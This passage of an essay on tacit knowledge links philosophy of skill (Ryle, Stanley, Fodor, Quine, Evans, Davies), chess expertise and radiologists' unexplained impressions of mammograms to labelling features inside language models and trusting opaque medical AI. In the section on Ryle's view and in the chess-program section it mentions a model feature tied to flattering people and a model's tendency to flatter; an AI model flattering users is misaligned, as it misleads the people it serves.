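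The medical evidence comes mainly from a patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery for epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he watched only its reflection in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before. Bzdak uses his case to argue against Stanley and Williamson, since H.M. seems to have gained know-how without retaining any new facts.

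Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that H.M. received spoken instructions every time. They also cite a 2010 experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when the experimenters explained the tool and its use again each day. Someone who had to be told before every match what a racket is would hardly count as a skilled tennis player. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that skill requires knowledge of what to do. They call what the patients kept "motor acuity", which makes movements smoother and less variable. They compare it to how people get better at judging the angle of a line, and say it is not knowledge.

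This defence of intellectualism concedes a good deal. The knowledge that the patients lacked was easy to put into words, because the experimenters did so every day. The improvement in the patients' hand movements is much closer to what people cannot describe about riding or catching, and on Stanley and Krakauer's account it has no factual content. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that the argument treats knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing even though it makes one depend on the other. Pavese wants to keep more of the skill within intellectualism, so she counts the brain's control of movement as a practical representation too, though one that does not use concepts.

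### Saying "this way"

If skilled people know facts about how they do things, it may seem odd that they often fail to state them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered in 1968 that explaining is a separate skill, and that the best practitioner need not be the best teacher. Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but cannot describe how he does it. The boxer can still swing his fists and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." His sentence expresses a true proposition by using the demonstrative "this", a word that gets its meaning from what the speaker is pointing to or showing.

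Stanley and Krakauer note that ordinary factual knowledge can also be like this. Someone who sees only the edge of a mysterious object can know that this object is partly hidden, but may have no other way of saying which object it is. They argue that if saying "this" counts as putting knowledge into words, the boxer has done so, and if it does not, plenty of factual knowledge cannot be put into words either.

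But a demonstration lasting a few seconds shows only part of how the boxer fights, and it may not reveal what he would do against a taller opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem, so "this way" may not pick out the general method that the boxer is supposed to know. An onlooker who already boxes might fill in the rest, but a beginner probably could not.

Some skilled people hold false beliefs about what they do. Ball players think they watch the ball all the way, but their eyes jump ahead of it, and most of Reed and colleagues' catchers never mentioned the cue they were thought to be using. An intellectualist can say that the player also has a true belief about how to catch, provided that believing something only means being disposed to act in ways that would succeed if it were true. This reply works, but it makes the player's factual knowledge hard to distinguish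 from a disposition to catch the ball, which is close to Ryle's original view.

### What each view predicts about labels

Neither Ryle nor Stanley was writing about neural networks, so we have to infer what their views predict about labels. The philosopher David Chalmers comes closest to the question in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though he doesn't apply either of their views. He distinguishes the concepts active in a model from the propositions it represents and its attitude to them, such as treating them as true or as goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

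On the intellectualist view, there may be something to describe even when researchers can't find a label for it. The view also implies that a correct label for every feature might not be enough, because the fact behind a skill would depend on how the features combine. Some of the content might be expressible only by a demonstrative, such as "this pattern", said while showing the passages on which a feature is active. That would help only people who can see what the passages have in common, just as the boxer's demonstration would help only someone who has seen a fight. Chalmers allows that some of a model's propositions may have no expression in any human language, and suggests that researchers may need new notation for them.

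Different versions of intellectualism would have researchers look for different things in a model. If Pavese is right, the content of a skill consists of instructions that the system can carry out. The smallest operations in a neural network are simple arithmetic, so a complete set of such instructions already exists, but it is far too long to serve as a label. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) argue instead that a skilled person keeps gaining new knowledge to act on, as an outfielder comes to know where a ball will land. The equivalent in a model would be brief representations of facts in its activations while it works. Researchers might be able to describe each of these but not the skill that produces them.

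On Ryle's view, a feature could be essential to a skill without standing for anything. The best description of it would then be what the model tends to do when the feature is active. Chalmers gives a possible example from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which has a feature labelled "sycophancy" that is active when the model flatters people. People can flatter without having the concept of flattery, and perhaps models can too, so the label may name a tendency rather than an idea. It is still a good label, so Ryle's view doesn't imply that features will lack labels. Like Polanyi's account of machines, it is a reason to look for a feature's label in its effect on the output. Ryle also thought the reasons for a skilled person's success could always be stated in principle, so his view doesn't support the claim that some skills are indescribable.

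An unlabelled feature is compatible with both views. Researchers would have better evidence of factual content if they could make a state false and the model then acted as if it were true. Kenneth Li and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with a network they had trained to play the board game Othello. They could read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network chose moves that better suited a white tile. But they had to decide beforehand which facts to look for, and nobody can run the same test on an undescribed feature without first guessing what it represents.

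## Rules that guide behaviour without being stated

In the 1960s, linguists and philosophers began to explain skills by rules that people follow but cannot state. Their main example was grammar. English speakers know that "he" is not Tom in "He said that Tom was ill" but could be in "Tom said that he was ill". Most people who follow this rule have never heard of it, and linguists state it in terms of how the parts of a sentence nest inside one another. Word order alone does not explain it, because "he" comes before "Tom" in "When he got home, Tom was ill" and can still refer to him.

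Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, argued that every speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that gives a structure to each of an unlimited number of sentences. Speakers may be unable to become aware of these rules, and their reports about them may be wrong. Chomsky compared linguistics to the study of vision, which has to explain what people see and not just what they say about it. Although speakers largely can't report their grammar, he thought it could be described, and that describing it was the linguist's job. He warned that a grammar specifies what a speaker knows, not how the speaker puts a sentence together.

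### Fodor's little man

If people use rules they cannot state, something in them must apply those rules, which raises the problem of Ryle's regress. Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, answered with a deliberately crude story about a little man who lives in your head and keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he fetches a book on how to do it and presses a button for each instruction. One button sets off wheels, cogs and levers that make your left hand take hold of the lace. When he reaches the word "end", he puts the book back.

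The little man in Fodor's account of tying shoes seems to need a little man of his own, but Fodor gives him a staff instead. A shop foreman is in charge of grasping shoelaces, and workers under him search for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. Each job is simpler than the one above it, so the chain can end in steps that a mechanism could carry out without knowing anything. Fodor admits that the little man stands in for psychological faculties that nobody has yet specified.

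Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of how knowledge that people cannot consciously access can explain their behaviour. The paper also proposes a test for such knowledge. If the best simulation of a person tying shoes follows certain steps, then the person tacitly knows that those steps are how to tie shoes, whether or not they can explain the steps. The test works only if one simulation is best, but two simulations with different rules might match the person's behaviour equally well.

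### Quine's schoolboys

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought this was a serious problem for Chomsky. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagines two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences, one old-fashioned and based on Latin, the other modern. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, and boys at another learn it from the second. They all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, who learned neither.

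According to Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, whereas anything can fit a rule, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. Chomsky needed something in between, a rule that guides native speakers although they cannot state it. Quine asked what evidence could show that speakers were following one such grammar rather than another that allows the same sentences.

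For example, the two grammars might divide "Tom saw Sue" differently, one into "Tom" and "saw Sue", the other into "Tom saw" and "Sue". Asking speakers which division is right would not help, because the linguists themselves do not yet know what the question means. Quine accepted that other behaviour might settle it, such as how speakers are willing to change a sentence. English speakers say "Tom saw Sue and so did Max", where "did" stands in for "saw Sue", but no equally handy word stands in for "Tom saw". This favours the first division. Quine objected that supporters of tacit rules had not explained how to find them, but he did not claim that such rules were impossible.

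Similarly, a feature's label can correctly predict when the feature is active but describe a rule that the model does not use.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans offered a way to meet Quine's demand in his 1981 essay "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge". He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, as in "Anna sleeps", so the language has 100 sentences.

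Ten names and ten predicates can form 100 sentences, and a speaker could understand all of them in two ways. She might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, as if she had learned a phrase book. Or she might have 20, one for each word, and use the disposition for "Anna" in all ten sentences about Anna. A theory of the second speaker also needs a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Both speakers give the sentences the same meanings, so we cannot tell them apart from a list of what they understand.

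Evans's answer was to look at how they learn and what they lose. Suppose each speaker has learned "Anna sleeps", "Anna sings" and "Ben sleeps". The speaker with a disposition for each word can understand "Ben sings" the first time she hears it, but the other has to learn it separately. They differ in other ways too:

| What happens | 100 separate dispositions | 20 shared dispositions |
|---|---|---|
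| The speaker acquires one new disposition | She understands one more sentence | She understands ten more, if the new word is a name |
| An injury destroys one disposition | She loses one sentence | She loses all ten sentences with that word |
| One disposition changes | One sentence changes its meaning for her | Ten sentences change together |

Neither speaker has to say anything about how she understands the language. Wright (1986) explains that Evans takes the axioms of a theory of meaning to describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, rather than things that speakers implicitly believe. These dispositions have to be real states that cause the speaker's responses. Otherwise the phrase-book speaker would also count as having a disposition for "Anna", since she too responds correctly to every sentence about Anna.

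The evidence is not conclusive. An injury could destroy ten separate dispositions at once if the brain happened to store them side by side. Evans also chose an easy contrast, since Quine already accepted that nobody learns a real language one sentence at a time, and both of Quine's grammars were compact. To choose between the grammars, a linguist would have to find cases where they group sentences differently, and then see which sentences people learn or lose together.

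### Davies's three conditions

The philosopher Martin Davies developed this idea into a definition of tacit knowledge and in 1990 asked whether neural networks could meet it. Céline Budding has since applied the definition to language models. *What Do Large Language Models Know* (Budding, 2025) places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge, because its programmers wrote the rules into it. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about slitted and round pupils, even if it uses neither.

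To explain what Davies requires beyond conformity, Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It has tacit knowledge if it meets three conditions:

1. Semantic description: its inputs and outputs stand for something. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" clearly do.
2. Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, one internal mechanism produces them all. Davies calls it a causal common factor. All the questions about the Eiffel Tower should go through one mechanism and all those about the Brandenburg Gate through another.
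3. Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together share some physical property that sends them to the right mechanism. For example, the same unit might be active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Causal systematicity is the main condition, and it applies Evans's distinction between the two speakers to networks. A network that has memorised each answer separately may give the same answers as one with a mechanism for each landmark. But if researchers change the Eiffel Tower mechanism, every answer about the tower should change, whereas changing one memorised answer should not affect the others. Quine asked for this kind of evidence, and researchers can collect it far more easily from a network than from a person.

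Davies requires only the inputs and outputs to have a meaning that someone could put into words, not the mechanism that links them. Budding notes that causal common factors may or may not have semantic descriptions of their own. So a network could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense through an internal state that nobody can label. Researchers could establish that the state exists, and which answers depend on it, before they had a label for it. In practice, the common pattern in those answers would often suggest one.

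Davies nevertheless denied that ordinary neural networks qualify. In their distributed representations, each item is a pattern across many units, and the pattern varies with context. A network may represent coffee slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two representations have no property that is exactly the same, the same mechanism won't necessarily process both. Davies concluded that such networks lack syntactic structure and therefore causal systematicity.

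This is a demanding standard, since two patterns can differ slightly and still have the same effect.

### Whether language models qualify

Budding replaces the requirement for an identical property with a weaker one. The model only needs to place inputs with similar meanings close together, so that they are likely to go through the same processing. She argues that language models do this in their embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers and gives words with similar meanings similar lists.

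Budding treats the embedding layer's output as containing information about context, but in a standard language model this layer gives "coffee" the same numbers wherever it appears, and context has its effect in later layers. Two sentences that both contain "coffee" therefore do share an identical property at the start, as Davies wanted. The weaker condition is more useful for sentences that mean the same thing in different words, and for the later layers, where patterns do shift with context. It doesn't specify how similar the patterns must be, and Budding relies on experiments to show that similar inputs share a mechanism.

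Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. She discusses their results for GPT-J, a 2021 model far less capable than current ones. They used a method called causal tracing. They first disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The ones that mattered most included activations in the MLP modules of the middle layers.

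Meng and colleagues suggested that these modules work like a store of paired keys and values. For example, a key would represent the Eiffel Tower, and its value would contain facts about the tower, such as its location. To test this, they edited one module so that the model would place the tower in Rome. They measured whether the change carried over to other wordings and left unrelated facts alone. Budding reports that the edits did well but not perfectly on both measures, and takes this as preliminary evidence that the modules act as causal common factors.

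Later work has weakened the claim about where the facts are stored. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had identified. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact at that spot, because the edit may override the fact somewhere between input and output. Budding accepts that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factor, and suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers.

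This counts less against the claim that a common factor exists somewhere. If one edit changes the answers to many questions, those questions must share some processing at the point of the edit. But the edit takes effect at the end of the tower's name, and Budding's examples of different wordings all contain "Eiffel Tower", so it is not surprising that they share something. A better test would refer to the tower without naming it, such as by calling it the iron landmark that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair. If the edit also changed the answers to those questions, the case for a common factor tied to the fact, and not just to the name, would be much stronger.

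Even then, philosophers could dispute whether this is knowledge. A speaker can follow a rule of syntax without having the concepts needed to state it, and may use it only to form and understand sentences, whereas people can use a belief for almost any purpose. Budding sets this question aside and treats tacit knowledge as a way to explain what a system does. This approach is more useful for comparing experts and models because it does not depend on whether the model knows anything in a fuller sense.

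### Two senses of tacit

Budding distinguishes two senses in which a rule can be tacit. A rule is tacit in the epistemic sense if an observer has to do interpretive work to find it. It is tacit in the metaphysical sense if the structure that guides behaviour has no semantic description even in principle. Suppose a network has learned to make verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers find the part that does this after a long investigation with special tools. The rule is tacit in the epistemic sense, because it took this work to find, but explicit in the metaphysical sense, because the researchers can describe it.

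Knowledge that is tacit in the metaphysical sense is close to indescribable. The epistemic sense covers undescribed knowledge, but also rules that researchers have already worked out with effort. Nearly everything anyone has learned about the inside of a language model is tacit in this second sense, including features with excellent labels. So when someone calls a model's knowledge tacit, we still know little about whether anyone can describe it.

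Budding adds that whether a structure has a description depends partly on the describer's concepts. A structure that everyday language cannot capture may be easy to describe in scientific or technical terms. For example, most speakers lack the vocabulary to state the rule for "he" and "Tom", and linguists had to develop it. A researcher who fails to label a feature may likewise lack a concept that somebody will later invent.

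Failed attempts at labelling therefore can't show that a feature is tacit in the metaphysical sense. Showing that would require an argument that covers every vocabulary people could learn. Budding gives no example of a structure that meets this standard, and she treats the search for causally relevant structures as empirical whichever sense of "tacit" is used.

### The chess program's queen

A pattern in behaviour may sometimes have no corresponding internal state to describe. In a 1977 review of a later book by Fodor, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a chess program designer's criticism of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program stated or represented that it should bring its queen out early.

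Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. In one uninteresting case, the program might contain a general rule to use its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and so form the goal of moving the queen during play. A researcher who examined the running program would find that goal.

In a more interesting version, the program brings its queen out early even though it considers its pieces in order, starting with the lowest rated, and moves on to the next piece only if it finds no acceptable move. The programmer designed the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game and rewarded aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the weaker pieces' moves all score badly, and the program soon reaches the queen. Each part of the program can be described clearly without mentioning early queen moves.

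The cause may instead lie partly outside the program. The program might use weak tactics to control the centre of the board, and good opponents might respond in a way that leaves only the queen able to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They lead to his house, but nobody could work out the address from them without the streets or a map. Similarly, the early queen moves result from the program and its opponents together, and Cummins remarks that the goal really belongs to the opponents.

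He also considers a program that does contain the instruction to bring the queen out early, but denies that even this system believes or knows the rule. It carries out the instruction but cannot use it as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing a rule about stretching. Davies would probably disagree about the chess program, since the instruction is a single mechanism behind a whole family of moves. His requirement for semantic description would still exclude the rubber band, because a pull and a stretch do not stand for anything.

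Davies's test also helps to separate Cummins's cases. If the program contains the instruction, removing it should stop the early queen moves and leave most other play unchanged. If the cause is the scoring system, reducing the reward for aggression might also stop them, but it would change many other moves too, because the common cause would not be specific to the queen. If the cause is the way good opponents respond, the tendency might disappear against weak opponents without any change to the program.

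All of these tendencies can be described. The designer described the rival program's habit in one short sentence, but that sentence fits the program's play and may not match any part of the program. Similarly, a language model's tendency to flatter, for example, could come from many features that each do something else. Researchers could then label every feature correctly and find none for flattery. They would have to discover the tendency by watching what the model does, and explain it by how the features work together.

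## Expert intuition in chess and medicine

A strong chess player often sees a good move at once and works out the reasons later, if at all. Psychologists' main explanation is that the player recognises patterns from thousands of earlier positions. If so, an observer might be able to describe the patterns even though the player can't list them. Radiologists' intuition is harder to describe, because they can sometimes tell that a scan is abnormal when there is nothing specific on it to point to.

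### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, himself a chess master, asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, compares five grandmasters with five "experts", strong players well below grandmaster level, on the same difficult position. Many people assume that the best players calculate further ahead, but the averages were close:

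| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line calculated (counting each side's moves) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |

One slow expert accounts for most of the difference in time. But four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed the chance to win.

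De Groot concluded that masters gain their advantage when they first look at a position and see what kind it is and which moves deserve attention. To test this, he showed four players positions from little-known master games, usually for two to ten seconds, and had them reproduce the positions from memory. Max Euwe, a former world champion, scored 93 percent on average. De Groot, who took part as the master, scored 91 percent. A former champion of Utrecht scored 70 percent, and a weaker player scored 53 percent.

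The two strongest players often remembered what the pieces were doing better than where they stood. Euwe recalled that the king was completely hemmed in, so he inferred that something had to be standing on the square next to it and placed a knight there. In another position, the experimenter had left out a bishop by mistake. De Groot reasoned at length about where it must have been, because he thought that side could not be a whole piece down.

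In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test and added random positions. A master, a strong club player and a beginner each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore did not come from a better general memory.

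Chase and Simon proposed that players remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, as single items. Short-term memory has room for only about five items, so someone who can remember 20 or more pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. Chase and Simon did not expect players to be able to report their chunks, so they timed how quickly the players put down the pieces. They counted a piece as part of the same chunk if it followed the previous one within two seconds. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, supports the two-second boundary, but its masters used much larger chunks than the only master in the 1973 study, who was rather inactive. The replication suggests that masters also store larger frameworks, called templates.

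Experts keep some of their advantage on random material, although textbooks went on to repeat that they lose all of it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group winning 12 or more would be 14 in 8,192, or about 0.0017. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master placed two pieces on average and the beginner three.

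Stronger players' advantage on random boards is small, roughly one piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. It also fits the theory, because a player who knows more chunks will more often find one on a random board by chance. Gobet and Simon's computer simulations of chunk learning produced the same effect.

### Recognition or an unanalysable whole

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, built a general theory of intuition on this work. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he holds that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He imagines a cook in Singapore whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then says she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. On Simon's account, a cue in the situation brought back information from her memory that contained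 the answer. She is aware of the answer but not of how she reached it. Simon compares this to recognising a friend, which was also Polanyi's example.

Simon thought a computer could reproduce expert intuition with a long list of rules of the form "if these cues are present, do that". The expert could not report these rules, but an observer who worked them out could write them down. If Simon is right, experts' inability to report their intuition does not support the idea that some skills are indescribable.

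The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Simon that intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes long practice. They disagreed about almost everything else. In *Mind over Machine*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, learners pass through five stages:

1. Novices follow rules that ignore the context, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. Advanced beginners start to notice things that depend on the situation.
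3. Competent performers make deliberate plans.
4. Proficient performers see at a glance what matters, but still have to work out what to do about it.
5. Experts understand the situation and respond to it intuitively.

The Dreyfus brothers argue that experts can't state their rules because they no longer use any. Gobet and Chassy's *Expertise and Intuition* quotes the brothers' claim that a chess player stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole". If that were true, an observer who looked for the cues behind a master's move would find none to describe.

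The evidence for this is thin. The Dreyfus brothers had an international master play chess while adding up numbers read aloud to him, and he still did well against a slightly weaker master. But Gobet and Chassy point out that in larger controlled experiments, players chose considerably worse moves when distracted by this kind of task. Expertise does not always replace abstract thought either. Physicists, for example, solve problems at a more abstract level than novices do. Dreyfus also argued that programs that search through possible moves could not play chess at expert level, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using such a search.

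Simon's theory has gaps. A chess position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and the Dreyfus brothers objected that he did not explain how the player chooses between them. De Groot thought intuition also combines familiar elements into new solutions. Even so, recognition seems to account for a great deal of chess skill. Gobet and Chassy cite a study in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved less than 5 percent.

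Dreyfus considered neural networks as a model of intuition but wrote in 1992 that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a network that played fast chess at grandmaster level without a program to search through future moves. Nobody had written Simon's if-then rules into it, and whether it had learned something equivalent depends on its internal states.

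Experts' feeling that they see something as a whole is weak evidence that they use no separate cues. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) compares this feeling to reading, where most people think they recognise whole words at a glance. In experiments it describes, people asked whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without realising it.

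Birdwatchers recognise distant birds by what they call "jizz", an overall look that they cannot break down. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail, which had presumably been one of their cues.

De Groot noticed that one chess player may know a method explicitly while another knows it only intuitively, and that both will use it when the position requires it. So one expert may be able to describe a skill that another cannot.

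### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to search the image. They still picked out 70 percent of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 97 percent when they had unlimited time. Kundel and Nodine suggested that a first impression of the whole image guides the eyes to places worth checking.

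Later experiments with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, found an impression that does not guide the eyes anywhere. In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016), radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second. They rated how abnormal it was and then marked the abnormality on an outline of the breast. The study measures how well they told the two kinds of scan apart by

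$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of abnormal scans that a radiologist calls abnormal and $F$ is the share of normal scans that they call abnormal. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who is guessing has a $d'$ of 0.

For images of a single breast, $d'$ was 1.16. With that score, a radiologist with no bias towards either answer would be right about 72 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent that one of the researchers gave in an interview with the Boston radio station WBUR (2016). But the radiologists did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was.

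The radiologists could even do the task, though less well, when the image showed only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other. Their $d'$ was 0.59, corresponding to about 62 percent correct. These images contained no tumour, so the radiologists could not have glimpsed one by chance.

Evans and colleagues then tried to find out what the radiologists were responding to. A difference between the two breasts may help but is not necessary, since the radiologists succeeded with only one breast in view. Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor, but other radiologists' density ratings barely correlated with the abnormality ratings. Removing the coarse patterns from the images and leaving the fine detail made little difference to performance ($d'$ of 0.97, against 1.06 for unaltered images), but keeping only the coarse patterns reduced $d'$ to 0.26.

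The signal is also spread out. Radiologists looked at small patches, each about an eighth of a breast, that did not include a tumour. A single patch gave a $d'$ of only 0.33 to 0.40. If eight patches provided independent evidence, combining them would multiply this by the square root of eight:

$$0.33 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 0.93, \qquad 0.40 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 1.13$$

So faint evidence from all over the breast could in principle explain how well radiologists do with a whole image. The actual figure for a whole healthy breast was lower, at 0.59, probably because neighbouring patches carry some of the same information.

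Other studies used mammograms from before the cancer was visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 images to 23 radiologists and other breast physicians. They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image from a woman with current or later cancer gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The median scores were:

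| What the image showed | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| A breast with cancer | 0.813 |
| The healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other | 0.648 |
| An earlier scan with signs that the original readers had missed | 0.642 |
| An earlier scan with no visible sign | 0.555 |

For the last group, 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, and the result held when Brennan and colleagues removed the two images with the worst ratings. In *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms* (Evans, Culpan and Wolfe, 2019), all the scans from women who later developed cancer were taken three years before it became visible. American and British radiologists reached an AUC of about 0.54. When the experimenters mixed in scans with visible tumours, only the six most experienced readers in a new group could reliably detect the early cases.

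Looking for longer does not seem to help. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent difference between looking for half a second and looking for an unlimited time. But removing coarse patterns from the image can help. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Raat and Evans, 2023) found that two of the four filters that did this improved radiologists' detection of cancer in scans taken years before it was visible.

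*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* concludes that there are probably two kinds of first impression, one that leads the eyes to a particular place and one that arises from the image as a whole. The second kind is the closest human parallel to a machine feature without a label. Ball catchers use a cue that an observer can state in a sentence, a chess player can point to the pieces that prompted a move, and Stanley's boxer can give a demonstration. But a radiologist looking at a healthy breast has no tumour to point to and can only indicate the whole image. Radiologists cannot report what the signal is, and researchers do not know exactly what it is either.

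Still, the signal can be described in part. Within a few years, researchers established that it is in the fine texture, is spread across the breast, and is not simply density. Someone may eventually identify the texture. Radiologists seem to learn to detect the signal through practice. Non-experts performed at chance, and in the 2019 study performance rose with the number of mammograms that readers had seen in the past year. People without medical training can partly learn to detect the signal when told only which category each image belongs to.

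The signal is also weak. Suppose a clinic screened 10,000 women on first impressions alone and correctly classified 72 percent of both those with breast cancer and those without it. About 0.3 percent of women at screening have breast cancer, or 30 of the 10,000. The clinic would recall about 22 of them, along with roughly 2,800 healthy women, so fewer than one in a hundred of those recalled would have cancer. The researcher who spoke to WBUR said nobody would ever want to screen women this way.

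The part of a radiologist's skill that is hardest to state is also the least reliable. Radiologists do better when they search the image, and they can then usually say what they found and where. This matters for the argument from precedent, which starts from experts who are reliable but cannot state their skill.

### When to trust an intuition

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of intuition but agreed on when to trust it. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopted Simon's account of intuition as recognition and set two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a long time to learn those regularities, with prompt and clear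 feedback. They warned that people's confidence in their own intuitions is not a reliable guide to their accuracy.

Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting fails the first because too much depends on events that no cue predicts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. The experts did little better than chance on many questions, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

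Misleading feedback can also make an intuition seem better than it is. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself. Because his predictions came true, he learned to trust them.

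Radiology is somewhere in between. Kahneman later pointed out that anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, whereas radiologists rarely hear whether their diagnoses were right or what they missed. For scans taken three years before a tumour appears, useful feedback would come years late, if at all. Radiologists may instead learn the signal from women who already have visible cancer, because the signal is present throughout their breast tissue.

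Neural networks easily meet half of the second condition, because training gives them far more practice than any person could have, with feedback after every example. But this teaches them the regularities of the training data, which may not hold where someone later uses the model. The typhoid doctor had the same problem, because he too had excellent feedback from a misleading environment.

### From opaque doctors to opaque models

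Some ethicists argue that if patients can rely on doctors who cannot fully explain their judgements, they can also rely on models that cannot. The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and that nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood. Some plausible medical explanations have also turned out to be wrong. London concludes that doctors should care more about whether careful testing has shown a system to be accurate than about whether anyone can explain it.

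John Zerilli and colleagues argued in the same year that people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Judges and doctors give reasons for their decisions without describing what their neurons did, and those reasons may not reflect how they actually decided. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that it is sometimes right to expect more transparency from an algorithm.

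People trust doctors who can't fully explain their judgments, so a missing explanation is not enough to rule a system out. But people have other reasons to trust those doctors, and the reasons may not apply to a given opaque model, so the comparison doesn't show that the model deserves trust.

One of those reasons is a track record. London's examples support this, since doctors came to rely on aspirin because it worked. Models can also build a track record. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the system found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening and reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. This is strong evidence for using that system in similar clinics, with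 radiologists still making the decisions. It is much weaker evidence for using a different model, or for using the system in a hospital with different scanners.

People also know a good deal about how other people fail. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Although the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. The mistake is alarming, but psychologists had already found the same kind of blindness in people watching a basketball game. Hospitals can plan for such errors, for example by having a second person read the scan with a different question in mind.

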